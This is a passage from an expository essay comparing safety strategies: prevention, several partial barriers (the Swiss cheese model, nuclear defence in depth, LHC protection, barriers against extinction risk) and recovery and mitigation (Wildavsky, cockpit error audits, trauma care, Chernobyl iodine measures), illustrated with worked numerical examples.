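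In Japan the harm came mainly through electricity prices, which rose when all the country's reactors stopped after Fukushima and imported fossil fuels replaced them. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) compares deaths across regions where prices rose by different amounts, using data from the 21 largest cities, home to 28 per cent of the population. It finds that where electricity became more expensive, people used less of it and more of them died in very cold weather. It estimates at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014, slightly more than the 1,232 it attributes to the evacuation around the damaged plant. The estimate does not include any deaths from dirtier air.

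The paper's conclusion that the shutdown killed more people than the accident doesn't settle whether the shutdown was a mistake. The government closed the other reactors to prevent another accident, at a time when inspectors did not yet know how many other plants shared the same weakness against earthquakes and flooding. Judging that decision requires comparing the deaths from cold with the accidents that might have occurred between 2011 and 2014 if the reactors had kept running. The government could also have prevented some of the deaths without restarting any reactors, by helping poorer and older people with their heating bills.

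## The case for several partial barriers

Some hazards remain because people need the benefits that come with them. Surgeons still use concentrated potassium chloride, and many countries still run nuclear reactors. Many safety specialists think effort is better spent on protecting against such hazards with several barriers in succession, each of which sometimes fails, than on trying to build a single barrier that never does. With several barriers, the hazard can do harm only if all of them fail on the same occasion. The specialists' case rests partly on how past accidents happened and partly on arithmetic.

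### The Swiss cheese model

James Reason, a psychologist writing for doctors, gave the best-known illustration of this view in *Human error* (2000). He compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese standing one behind another. A slice might be an automatic shutdown, an anaesthetist watching a patient, or a written procedure, and each hole is a weakness in that defence. A hole in one slice usually does no harm because the next slice is solid at that point. Harm follows when holes in many slices line up for a moment and the hazard passes through them all.

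The holes in these barriers keep opening, closing and moving, unlike the holes in real cheese. A nurse who reads labels carefully at ten in the morning may read them badly at the end of a night shift. So if an inspector finds every barrier sound on Monday, that is only weak evidence that they will be sound on Thursday.

Reason traced the holes to two sources. *Active failures* are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the equipment. They include slips, lapses, mistaken decisions and breaches of procedure, and their effect on the defences is usually brief. *Latent conditions* are weaknesses that designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers have left in the system, sometimes years earlier. In the potassium chloride mix-up, picking up the wrong ampoule is an active failure, while storing the concentrate next to the water and having too few nurses on duty at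 night are latent conditions.

A latent condition can make errors more likely, as short staffing does, or weaken the barrier that should catch them, as when false alarms are so frequent that staff stop trusting the alarm. It can result from a reasonable decision. A hospital that buys all its ampoules from one supplier may save money and avoid shortages, but end up with a shelf of containers that look alike.

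Reason's example of active failure was the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, where operators broke the plant's procedures and switched off one safety system after another. He thought that investigators who stop at such acts miss most of the causes, because nearly all such acts have earlier causes at higher levels of the organisation. He reported that about 90 per cent of quality lapses in aviation maintenance were judged blameless. Punishing or retraining individuals can do little to prevent such errors.

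The distinction matters for prevention because one source is easier to predict than the other. Nobody can predict which nurse will pick up the wrong ampoule, or when, but anyone who looks at the shelf can see that the ampoules are alike. Reason compared active failures to mosquitoes. Swatting them one at a time doesn't stop more from coming, so it is better to drain the swamps where they breed and put up better defences. He divided the management of error into two tasks, reducing the number of dangerous errors and building systems that can tolerate the rest, and he assumed that the first would never completely succeed.

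A hospital cannot calculate anything from the Swiss cheese picture, because it doesn't show how many barriers are enough, how big their holes are, or whether the holes line up by chance or for a shared reason. An investigator who looks for holes after an accident will always find them, since the accident got through, but finding them does not establish that another barrier would have been worth adding. The picture is most useful for turning attention away from the last person to touch the equipment and towards the barriers that should have made the mistake harmless.

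### Five levels of defence at a nuclear plant

Nuclear engineers had built successive defences into their plants long before Reason's article. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes international safety standards for nuclear plants, describes the current scheme in *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024). The original idea was to put several physical barriers between the radioactive material and the public. In a typical plant the barriers are, from the inside out, the fuel itself, the metal tubes around it, the sealed cooling circuit and the containment building. Engineers later added levels of protection to keep those barriers intact. An IAEA advisory group included defence in depth in its basic safety principles in 1988 and elaborated it in 1996.

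There are five levels, and each comes into play if the one before it fails:

1. *Prevent abnormal operation and failures.* Designers and builders aim for a robust plant of high quality, and operators run it within set limits.
2. *Detect failures and control abnormal operation.* Monitoring and protection systems catch a deviation, such as a small leak, before it turns into an accident.
3. *Control the accidents that designers planned for.* Safety systems, such as emergency cooling after a pipe breaks, keep the core from serious damage.
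4. *Limit severe accidents.* If the core begins to melt, operators follow separate guidelines and use further equipment to keep the radioactive material inside the containment.
5. *Limit the harm from a release.* Emergency teams on and off the site protect people from radiation, for example by evacuating them.

The first level prevents failures, and the second and third stop a failure from growing into a severe accident. The fourth is meant both to prevent a release of radioactive material and to limit its consequences, and the fifth is only mitigation. The scheme therefore covers most of the error-to-harm chain instead of concentrating barriers at one point. It also involves different organisations, since the plant's operator controls most of the first four levels but local and national authorities carry out much of the off-site emergency plan.

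According to the IAEA, the first level can fail because its measures did not work or because the designers never considered the mechanism that caused the trouble. Later levels can fail for the same reasons, and the second is the stronger argument for having different kinds of defence. A spare pump is useful if the main pump breaks down, but an unexpected flood may disable both. An evacuation plan is useful whatever caused the release, so it partly makes up for the errors that designers fail to foresee.

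The stated aim is that no single technical, human or organisational failure should cause harm, and that harmful combinations of failures should be very unlikely. This requires the levels to be independent of one another, but the agency asks for independence only "to the extent reasonably practicable", which is a significant concession. All five levels serve the same site, and some may depend on the same staff or power lines. The value of the whole scheme depends on how far the barriers fail separately in practice, which is an empirical question.

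Specialists also disagree about the boundary between Levels 3 and 4. Many plants have extra equipment to stop the core from melting in accidents worse than those in the basic design. Some specialists assign this equipment to Level 3 and others to Level 4. The choice affects which pumps and power supplies a plant must keep separate, because the agency wants these two levels in particular to be independent.

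The agency requires more than successive levels for the worst sequences. Some severe accidents could cause a large or early release that no containment could reasonably hold. Designers must show that such a sequence is physically impossible or, with a high level of confidence, extremely unlikely. The agency calls this *practical elimination*. It resembles the case for removing hazards, but it applies to one sequence of events and leaves the reactor in place.

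### What several modest barriers can achieve together

The five levels do not come with probabilities attached. Nuclear plants add a separate probabilistic analysis, and chemical engineers use a simpler version known as *layer of protection analysis*. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, a study of safety at large underground physics experiments, gives the underlying rule. If the barriers fail independently, the frequency of the accident is the frequency of the event that starts the sequence multiplied by each barrier's probability of failure:

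*f* = *f*₀ × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

Here *f*₀ is the number of initiating events per year, and each *q* is the probability that a barrier fails when it is needed. The rule applies to one sequence and one outcome at a time, because barriers differ in which failures they can stop.

In an example where all the figures are invented, a pump could overfill a storage tank with flammable liquid. The pump's control system sticks once in ten years on average, so there are 0.1 initiating events a year. When the liquid rises too high, an alarm sounds and an operator should stop the pump, but this fails one time in ten. If the liquid rises a little higher, it should run through an overflow pipe into a spare tank, but one time in ten the spare tank is already full. If it rises higher still, a separate switch should cut the power to the pump, but the switch fails one time in a hundred.

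With the alarm alone, the tank would overflow 0.01 times a year, or once in a century. The overflow pipe reduces this to once in a thousand years and the switch to once in 100,000 years:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year

To match the three modest barriers together, a single barrier would have to fail only once in 10,000 occasions. Such a barrier would be difficult to make, and proving its reliability would be harder still. To be 95 per cent confident that a barrier fails less than one time in ten, an engineer needs about 29 successful trials in a row. For one in a hundred the number is about 300, and for one in 10,000 it is about 30,000. An engineer could therefore check all three modest barriers with fewer than 400 trials, whereas the real pump would take 300,000 years to provide the 30,000 occasions needed to test the single barrier.

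Testing barriers one by one measures how often each fails, but not whether they tend to fail together. Multiplying the individual failure rates gives the rate at which all the barriers fail only if the failures are independent, so a plant that has tested every barrier separately may still have a much higher accident rate than the formula gives.

Losing one barrier also does less harm when there are several. Suppose that a maintenance crew disconnects the cut-off switch and forgets to reconnect it. The tank would then overflow once in 1,000 years on average instead of once in 100,000, but the alarm and the overflow pipe would still provide some protection. If the same crew disconnected the single excellent barrier, the tank would overflow once in ten years.

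Forgotten switches are a common problem because many barriers fail silently. People notice when a pump stops pumping, but a broken cut-off switch looks like a working one until it is needed. If the switch breaks once in ten years on average and somebody tests it every year, it will be out of order for about six months in every ten years, or 5 per cent of the time. Monthly tests would reduce that to about 0.4 per cent. The figure of one in a hundred therefore depends on the maintenance schedule as much as on the switch. Sakharov adds that a partial test can mislead, since a working sensor does not guarantee that the device it controls will respond.

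Engineers also use this kind of reasoning in reverse, to decide how good each barrier has to be. Todd and Kwiatkowski (2016), in *Risk and Machine Protection for Stored Magnetic and Beam Energies*, explain how this works for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The LHC is a 27-kilometre ring of superconducting magnets that guides beams of protons. Each possible failure gets a risk grade from 1 to 4. Engineers first consider whether a design change could remove the failure. If it could not, they add protective functions until the risk falls to grade 1.

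In one example, the system that keeps the beam on its path fails. The risk is grade 3 and must fall by two grades, and three protective functions together provide that reduction. In another, part of a magnet suddenly stops being superconducting and heats up. That risk is grade 4 and must fall by three grades, but only one function interrupts the sequence, by drawing the stored energy out of the circuit. Because no other function backs it up, it has to meet the most demanding of the three standards, so a designer who relies on a single barrier in effect has to make it nearly perfect.

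Besides the price of the equipment, each added barrier brings a risk of unnecessary shutdowns, which lose production or, at CERN, time for experiments. If each of three automatic barriers stops a plant needlessly once every five years, the plant will have about three needless stoppages in that time. Todd and Kwiatkowski treat the balance between protecting the machine and keeping it available as a crucial concern in design. At some point, the needless shutdowns caused by another barrier will lose more than the barrier saves by preventing accidents.

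### Dividing effort between early and late measures

Multiplying the failure probabilities also helps in deciding which barrier to improve. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), applied the idea to the largest possible loss. The three Oxford researchers grouped all protection against extinction into three layers. *Prevention* keeps a disaster from starting. *Response* keeps a disaster that has started from becoming a global one. *Resilience* enables some people to survive a global disaster and eventually recover. A risk leads to extinction only if it gets past all three:

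*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Here *p* is the probability of extinction from a particular risk over some period, such as the rest of the century. The probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a disaster is *c*, the probability that such a disaster becomes global is *g*, and the probability that the global disaster causes extinction is *e*.

The formula looks like the one for the tank, but it doesn't require the layers to be independent. Each factor refers only to the cases that got past the layer before it, so the product is correct by definition. But anyone who changes one factor and expects the others to stay the same is making an assumption.

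Suppose, again with invented figures, that *c* is 0.2, *g* is 0.5 and *e* is 0.1, so that *p* is 0.01, or 1 per cent. Halving any of the three factors halves *p* to 0.5 per cent, regardless of how large the factor was or how early it came. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that planners should compare relative reductions and look for the factor they can halve the most times with the money available.

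Comparing programmes only by how many percentage points each takes off a probability would mislead planners. Cutting *g* by 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.4, reduces the chance of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent. The same cut to *c*, from 0.2 to 0.1, reduces it to 0.5 per cent, and the same cut to *e*, from 0.1 to zero, eliminates it.

How to divide a budget then depends on what each halving costs. The first improvements in any layer are usually the cheapest. In the following example, each halving in a layer costs twice as much as the one before. Costs are in billions of dollars, and a partly funded programme achieves nothing.

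| Layer | First halving | Second halving | Third halving | Fourth halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Response | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Resilience | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |

With a small budget of $3 billion, the best choice is to spend everything on prevention, which would halve the chance of extinction twice, from 1 per cent to 0.25 per cent. Splitting the money equally between prevention, response and resilience would halve it only once, because $1 billion is not enough to complete a programme in either response or resilience.

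With $21 billion, however, the best choice is to buy the six cheapest halvings in the table, which cost exactly that amount. Three are in prevention, two in response and one in resilience, and together they cut the chance of extinction by a factor of 64, to about 0.016 per cent. Spending the whole sum on prevention would buy only four halvings and leave the chance four times as high. Dividing it equally among the layers would buy five. Spreading a large budget therefore means moving to another layer whenever the next improvement there is cheaper, rather than giving every layer the same share.

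A small budget is one of two exceptions that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recognise. They consider defence in depth the best strategy only for those who can spend a relatively large amount in total. A town that can afford only one flood measure should buy the best one. The same reasoning applies to a single charity that adds a little to what governments already spend. It can put all its money where the next halving of the risk is cheapest and leave others to spread spending across the barriers.

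The other exception is a factor that is close to 1 and cannot be reduced. A large asteroid impact would very probably cause a global disaster at once, and there may be little anyone could do to contain it, so money for response would be largely wasted. It would be better spent on prevention, by scanning the sky and developing ways to deflect asteroids, and on resilience, by securing food supplies for the years after an impact.

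A high factor is a warning sign, not proof that money would be wasted. Sometimes *g* is close to 1 because physics leaves no time to respond, as with the asteroid, and sometimes because nobody has made a plan, in which case the first halving could be cheap. For example, a country with no stock of protective equipment might greatly improve its response to an epidemic by filling a warehouse. Planners have to find out why a factor is high before they give up on reducing it.

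The paper also leaves out interactions between layers, as its authors point out. In their example, travel restrictions slow the spread of a pandemic but might also delay research on a treatment that would have made the disease survivable. The restrictions would then lower *g* and raise *e*. Prevention could have a similar side effect if it stopped mainly the milder disasters, because the rest would be harder to contain. In the earlier numerical example, if halving *c* raised *g* from 0.5 to 0.6, the chance of extinction would fall to 0.6 per cent instead of 0.5.

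Some conditions weaken all three layers (prevention, response and recovery) at once. A regional war may pose no danger of extinction, but it can damage the international cooperation that every layer needs. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether money does more good reducing such conditions or strengthening the layers against a particular risk.

### Counting the smaller disasters

The halving rule treats early and late layers alike because it counts only extinction. In *Saving lives in normal times is better to improve the longterm future* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vasco Grilo accepted that equal relative reductions at any layer have the same effect on the probability of extinction, but doubted that this probability was the right measure. Early layers face less severe events but are needed more often, so Grilo suggested spending more on prevention than on response,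 and more on response than on resilience.

The invented figures from the last example show why this is a reasonable objection. Halving any one factor has the same effect on extinction but a different effect on the disasters that stop short of it:

| Change | Chance of a disaster | Chance of a global disaster | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% | 1% |
| Prevention twice as good (*c* halved) | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
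| Response twice as good (*g* halved) | 20% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Resilience twice as good (*e* halved) | 20% | 10% | 0.5% |

Better prevention reduces all three chances, while better resilience reduces only the last. If the three improvements cost the same, anybody who cares at all about the smaller disasters should choose prevention. If prevention costs more, the choice depends on how much the smaller disasters matter compared with extinction.

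Cotton-Barratt replied to the post the same day and partly agreed. He wrote that the paper had dealt only with ways to reduce the risk of extinction. He added that society should give more weight to response, and especially to prevention, than that aim alone would suggest, because both also serve many of society's other values.

Grilo also made a bolder claim, that saving lives in normal times does more for the long-term future than saving them in catastrophes. The argument assumes that the probability of a fall in population declines with the size of the fall according to a power law, so each tenfold increase in size reduces the probability by the same factor. It also assumes that the value of saving a life rises in exact proportion to the fall, and that the cost of saving one is the same whatever the size of the disaster. Using probabilities from a forecasting tournament, Grilo calculated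 that saving a life when only a thousandth of the population remains has about 35 per cent of the expected value of saving one in normal times.

Cotton-Barratt objected to the power law because it makes the largest disasters rare by assumption. A new technology might cause extinction by a mechanism that plays no part in smaller disasters, so the record of smaller disasters could be a poor guide. Grilo replied that the most extreme wars and solar storms seem even rarer than a power law predicts. Neither could settle the matter with data, since no recorded disaster has killed most of humanity.

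Another commenter, Stan Pinsent, raised the more basic problem that Grilo's method compares disasters of exact sizes, while a real measure, such as a food reserve, would be useful across a wide range of sizes. Comparing ranges reverses the result. On Grilo's figures, a year that leaves between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the population alive is about 35 per cent as likely as one that leaves between a tenth and all of it, but each life saved in the worse year counts about a thousand times as much. The expected value of being able to save a life is therefore about 350 times higher across the worse range.

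The argument for favouring early layers is better without this calculation. It is enough that a disaster which kills a million people matters even if humanity survives, and that prevention is the layer most likely to save those people.

### Acting early and keeping the later barriers

Designers of hazardous machines have reached a similar balance. Sakharov, a physicist at CERN and Manhattan University, proposes that they put protection as early in the sequence as practicable and keep further barriers later in it for failures they cannot rule out. The options, in order, are eliminating or reducing the hazard, safer design, preventive barriers, automatic protection, measures that limit the damage, and finally procedures, personal protective equipment and emergency response. Sakharov does not intend this order as a strict ranking for every hazard.

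One reason to prefer upstream measures is that they are often passive in Haddon's sense, meaning they protect people without requiring them to act, as a radiation shield in a tunnel does but a breathing mask does not. Downstream measures are still worth keeping because an accident may follow a path the system's designers did not expect and bypass the early barriers.

This is a loose decision rule because nearly everything depends on the word "practicable". A designer cannot use it to tell when another million would achieve more if it were spent downstream instead of upstream. The halving rule can settle that question, but only for people who can estimate the probabilities and costs, which they often cannot do for a new kind of machine.

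The LHC is a good test of the rule because nobody can remove its main hazard, the beam energy that physicists need for their experiments. At full design intensity each of its two beams carries 362 megajoules, about as much energy as 87 kilograms of TNT. Todd and Kwiatkowski report that a sudden loss of 0.005 per cent of the beam at full energy can damage the machine. The magnets store far more energy, about 10 gigajoules in all, but the designers were able to reduce that hazard upstream. They divided the power supply into eight sections, so that the energy in each is similar to that in other accelerators.

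Later in the sequence, several systems can detect the same fault at different stages. If the current in a magnet goes wrong, electrical sensors can detect it before the beam has moved far. If they miss it, other instruments can pick up the change in the beam's path, and others can pick up particles that start to stray. Any of them can trigger a system that steers the beam out of the ring and into a block built to absorb it. But the sensors may all depend on that one disposal system, so they are less independent than they look.

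Barriers are also limited by how fast they can act, and even a reliable one adds nothing if it acts after the damage has occurred. A proton travels around the ring in 89 millionths of a second, and some failures can become dangerous within a few turns. No sensor and switch could react soon enough to the fastest failures, so engineers place solid absorbers where a stray beam would otherwise hit delicate equipment. These absorbers are the only barrier that can work against such failures, even though they come late in the sequence.

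CERN also learned that a risk analysis can badly underestimate the worst case. On 19 September 2008, while staff were testing the magnets' power supply, an electrical fault in one section of the ring turned into an arc. The arc caused extensive damage and released several tonnes of helium, which cools the magnets, into the tunnel. The helium escaped much faster than in the worst accident that an earlier risk analysis had considered credible. CERN's accelerators stayed shut for more than a year while engineers made repairs and added protection, including against failures they had underestimated.

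## The case for recovering from errors and limiting damage

CERN's engineers had studied their collider closely but still misjudged how fast helium could escape from it. Because nobody can foresee every failure, some specialists conclude that an organisation should spend less on preventing further errors once it has taken the obvious precautions. They want it to learn instead to notice errors quickly, undo them and repair any remaining damage.

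This view covers recovery, such as a nurse noticing the wrong ampoule before injecting it, and mitigation, such as a doctor treating the patient after the injection. Recovery often takes very little effort, while mitigation begins when somebody is already in danger.

### Wildavsky's case against "trial without error"

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the broadest argument for relying on recovery. He wrote a letter to *American Scientist* four days after the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979, in which a reactor in Pennsylvania overheated. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) argued that people become safer by making mistakes and correcting them. He was replying to the many people who thought the accident proved that the country had done too little to remove risk. If people may try only what is guaranteed to be free of error, they can't do anything new. He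 thought the steam engine would never have passed such a test.

Nine years later Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety*, turned this into a general theory of two strategies. *Anticipation* means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage, usually under central control. An example is forbidding a drug until its maker has proved it safe. *Resilience* means coping with unexpected dangers once they have appeared, and learning from them, as an industry does when it can quickly develop a drug for a new disease. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg use "resilience" more narrowly, for humanity's ability to survive a global disaster.

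Part of his argument is that precautions can waste effort, because people can imagine endless dangers but only a few will turn out to be real. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) described a choice between two errors. A society can omit a precaution it needed, or it can exhaust its resources on dangers that never arrive and have little left for the ones that do.

Wildavsky also argued that the same things can bring both safety and harm, so banning something new often leaves an older hazard in place. In an invented example, a disease kills 1,000 people a year and a new drug would save 200 of them. If a regulator takes three more years to make sure the drug is safe, 600 people die whom it could have saved. The delay is worth it only if the extra tests prevent more than 600 deaths, perhaps by revealing a side effect that doctors would have been slow to notice. Regulators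 have a reason to delay too long, because nobody blames them for the 600 deaths from a familiar disease, whereas the victims of an approved drug are easy to identify.

Wildavsky's most contentious idea was a "rule of sacrifice", which holds that a whole system stays safe only if its parts can take risks and sometimes fail. If twenty firms try different designs and three fail, the other seventeen can learn from the failures. A country that imposes one design everywhere has nothing to compare it with, and any flaw in the design will be present everywhere. For the same reason, he wanted a country to draw on several sources of energy, and he would have limited nuclear power if it had threatened to dominate.

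He accepted that some prevention was necessary, because relying entirely on resilience would overload people's capacity to respond. He proposed guarding against only the most likely or most dangerous evils, and complained that modern governments had gone much further.

Wildavsky thought that wealth made people safer because it gave them spare resources to deal with any danger, including those nobody had predicted. In a passage quoted in *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on his book, he compared the Los Angeles earthquake of 1971 with a slightly weaker one in Managua, Nicaragua, the next year. He put the toll in Managua at tens of thousands. Most estimates are lower, between about 5,000 and 11,000, but still far above the roughly 65 deaths in Los Angeles.

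The comparison is weak evidence for resilience. The Managua earthquake struck almost directly beneath the city, while the one in California was centred in mountains at the edge of Los Angeles. California had also been tightening its building rules since an earthquake in 1933, and such rules are a form of anticipation. Wealth helped pay for both stronger buildings and ambulances, so the low death toll doesn't show which saved more people.

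The American sociologist James Short, in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), raised a similar objection to Wildavsky's book as a whole. Wildavsky had pointed out that society kept getting safer even as new hazards arrived, and inferred that the benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short replied that many supposedly new hazards were old ones that scientists had only just discovered. He added that people were healthier partly because governments had monitored public health and acted early, the kind of activity Wildavsky wanted less of.

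### Errors that allow no second trial

According to Short, Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when people can predict what will happen and know what to do about it. If either condition is missing, he preferred to rely mostly on resilience, because precautions taken in ignorance may do more harm than good. Measles meets both conditions, since doctors know that it will spread among unprotected children and that a vaccine will stop it, but they can't predict a side effect that nobody has yet observed or know what to do about it.

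These conditions leave out how bad the damage could be and whether anybody could repair it. Trial and error works because people survive their errors and learn from them. If one failure could destroy a country or kill everybody, there may be nobody left to learn from it. Short worried that the natural world might be close to a point of damage from which it could not recover, and he thought Wildavsky's confidence in resilience was at worst dangerous.

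Wildavsky had seen the problem himself. He and Weiner wrote in 1978 that if the slightest error could spread through a system and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. In his book, he also accepts that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm. He and his critics therefore agreed that some hazards are exceptions, but disagreed about how many. The hardest cases involve permanent damage that nobody can predict well. Wildavsky's two conditions favour resilience in these cases, but resilience would be useless once the damage had occurred.

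Even when people survive an error, they may learn from it too late. Trial and error works only when mistakes are small and their results are prompt and visible. Builders used asbestos widely, exposing millions of people, before anyone realised that it caused disease, because the harm took decades to appear. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this a *latent risk*, in which many people do damage without knowing it, usually because the effect is indirect or delayed.

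The people who learn from an error are often not the ones who suffer from it. Short noted that Wildavsky counted total benefits and harms and paid little attention to who received them. Short also doubted that a company's short-term interests would lead it to learn from its mistakes, since it can often save money by hiding them. An industry that wants to learn from errors therefore has to make it safe for people to reveal them.

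### Avoiding, trapping and mitigating errors in the cockpit

In a *line operations safety audit*, a trained observer sits in a spare cockpit seat on an ordinary airline flight and records what goes wrong. The airline and the pilots' association agree beforehand that the records will be confidential and that no pilot will be punished for what the observer sees. Without that agreement, crews would be on their best behaviour and the observer would learn little.

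The audits grew out of *crew resource management*, which trains pilots to share information and check one another's work. In *Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management*, Helmreich, Wilhelm and colleagues treat this training as a way to manage human error, since no airline can eliminate it. Crews learn three lines of defence. They first try to *avoid* errors, for example by discussing a difficult approach beforehand. They then try to *trap* the errors they do make before these have an effect. For example, the second pilot may notice a wrong altitude setting before the aircraft responds. If an error has already had an effect, they *mitigate* it by bringing the aircraft back to a safe condition. Pilots use "mitigate" more broadly than accident researchers do, since they apply it even when no accident has begun.

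Merritt and Klinect (2006), in *Defensive Flying for Pilots*, report on 25 audits made between 2002 and 2006. Observers on 4,532 scheduled flights recorded 13,675 errors, about three per flight, and about 80 per cent of the flights had at least one. Crews mismanaged about a quarter of these errors. Of all errors, 6 per cent led to another error and 19 per cent led directly to an *undesired aircraft state*, a speed, position or setting that clearly reduced the aircraft's margin of safety. About a third of flights entered such a state.

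Crews failed to notice, or did not respond to, about 45 per cent of all errors. Since only 25 per cent had consequences, at least a fifth of all errors came to nothing even though nobody dealt with them. Much of the safety on these flights therefore came from the tolerance of the aircraft and procedures, and from luck.

The kind of error matters a good deal too:

| Kind of error | Share of all errors | Share of mismanaged errors |
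|---|---|---|
| Procedural, such as a missed checklist item | About half | Just under a quarter |
| Aircraft handling, such as a wrong speed or setting | About a third | About three quarters |
| Communication, such as a misheard instruction | About a sixth | A few per cent |

These shares mean that crews mismanaged more than half of their handling errors but only about one in eight procedural errors. An airline that counted errors without tracking their consequences would put most of its effort into checklists and neglect the errors that more often put an aircraft in danger.

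The audits also show that people don't always use an available recovery measure. On about 5 per cent of flights, the aircraft came in to land outside the limits for speed, height or position. Crews can break off such an approach, climb away and try again, but they did so in only about 5 per cent of these cases, or roughly 11 out of about 225. Merritt and Klinect suggest that pilots may have wanted to save time and fuel. Each time a crew carries on and lands safely, it also has more reason to think that carrying on is safe.

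Whether anybody can recover from an error depends partly on how long they have. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, call the time between an error and its first harmful result the *recovery interval*. This time is useful only if people can see that something is wrong and can undo what they did. Pilots who have programmed an approach to the wrong one of two parallel runways can do both, because they can see the runways and disconnect the autopilot. Merritt and Klinect advise them to steer by hand to the right runway first and find out why the error happened later. A nurse who has injected the wrong ampoule cannot see the mistake or undo the injection.

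Designers can lengthen the interval between an error and its consequences, or make errors easier to see. Darby (2013), in *Error Tolerance, Error Containment*, describes the Australian aviation regulator's example of an error-tolerant system, the regular inspection of aircraft. A crack in a wing grows slowly, so if one inspector misses it, another may find it before it reaches a critical length. Computers can make errors harder to see. Woods and colleagues cite the Therac-25, a 1980s radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses, as a case where operators could not tell from the display that anything was wrong.

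Another person is often better at catching an error than the person who made it. Woods and colleagues reviewed several studies of real and simulated emergencies at nuclear plants, and found that operators who misunderstood the state of the plant were corrected mainly by other crew members with a fresh point of view. This supports training crews to speak up. It also suggests that a person working alone lacks one of the best means of recovering from an error.

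There is less evidence that error management training makes flying safer. Continental Airlines held its first full audit in 1996, gave every pilot a one-day course and repeated the audit in 2000. According to the airline's head of safety, approaches that broke the rules for a stable descent fell by 70 per cent. But the airline had also formed committees to deal with the weaknesses found in the first audit, and there was no comparison with an airline that had done nothing.

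Other findings show which crews do better but not why. In *The link between safety attitudes and observed performance in flight operations*, pilots who thought well of their airline's safety culture trapped more errors and had fewer undesired aircraft states. Flight Safety Foundation's *Intentionally Noncompliant* reports later results from a collection of more than 20,000 observations at over 70 airlines. Crews who deliberately broke procedures were two to three times as likely to make other errors or to mismanage threats to the flight. Careful pilots may simply do better on all these measures, in which case changing pilots' attitudes or enforcing the rules would help less than these figures suggest.

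### Learning by making mistakes on purpose

Experiments on training give firmer evidence that practice with errors is useful. In most courses, learners follow exact steps so that they don't go wrong. In *error management training*, learners explore the task for themselves, and the instructor tells them that mistakes are welcome because people learn from them. The psychologists Nina Keith and Michael Frese combined 24 studies with 2,183 participants in *Effectiveness of Error Management Training* (2008). Some compared this method with step-by-step instruction, and others compared it with exploration without encouragement to make errors.

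Error management training improved performance by an average of 0.44 standard deviations, which would put a typical learner ahead of about two thirds of the comparison group. The benefit was larger after the course than during it, so an instructor who judged the method by performance in class would underrate it. The benefit was largest when the test differed in structure from the tasks people had practised. It was then 0.80 standard deviations, which would put a typical learner ahead of almost four fifths of the comparison group.

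This supports part of Wildavsky's case, because people who had practised recovering from mistakes coped better with unfamiliar problems. However, in many of the studies people were learning to use computer software, where a mistake wastes a few minutes. Practising this way on real patients or aircraft would be indefensible. A flight simulator lets pilots practise safely on errors that its designers know how to simulate, but it may leave out errors they did not think of.

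### What treatment can do for the injured

Emergency medicine provides the best measurements of how well people limit the damage once an accident has begun. A *trauma centre* is a hospital that keeps surgeons, blood and operating theatres ready at all hours for people with serious injuries. In *A National Evaluation of the Effect of Trauma-Center Care on Mortality* (2006), Ellen MacKenzie and colleagues compared 18 trauma centres with 51 other American hospitals. They followed 5,191 adults with moderate to severe injuries and adjusted for differences in age, injuries and other illnesses.

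Within a year, 10.4 per cent of the trauma centre patients had died, compared with 13.8 per cent of the others. The centres therefore saved about one life for every 29 patients they treated, and most of the benefit went to those with the worst injuries. The study did not assign patients to hospitals at random, so the adjustment may have missed some difference between the groups. Still, cutting the death rate by a quarter is a large effect for a change that does nothing to prevent the injury.

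Trauma care has a smaller effect across a whole population. In *The Effect of Organized Systems of Trauma Care on Motor Vehicle Crash Mortality* (2000), Avery Nathens and colleagues used American records from 1979 to 1995 to study crash deaths after states organised their ambulances and hospitals into trauma systems. Deaths began to fall about ten years after a state started, and after fifteen years they were 8 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been. In the same analysis, laws that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a seat belt reduced deaths by 13 per cent.

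A hospital can help only those who reach it alive. If half of all crash deaths happened at the roadside, a system that prevented a fifth of the rest would reduce total deaths by only a tenth. The ten-year delay also shows the risk of waiting until a new hazard appears to improve mitigation, because surgeons, dispatchers and ambulance crews take years to learn to work together.

### Iodine tablets and milk after Chernobyl

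The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 released large amounts of radioactive iodine-131. The iodine settled on grass, cows ate the grass, and children drank the milk. The thyroid, a small gland in the neck, collects iodine, so the children's thyroids received high doses and some of the children later developed thyroid cancer.

Officials can interrupt this sequence after the release in two ways. First, they can keep contaminated milk away from children. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so a dairy can turn the milk into cheese or powder and store it for eight weeks, after which less than 1 per cent of the iodine-131 is left. Second, officials can hand out tablets of ordinary iodine, which fill the thyroid so that it takes up less of the radioactive kind. The tablets work best if people take them shortly before exposure or within a few hours of it, and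 they do little good a day later.

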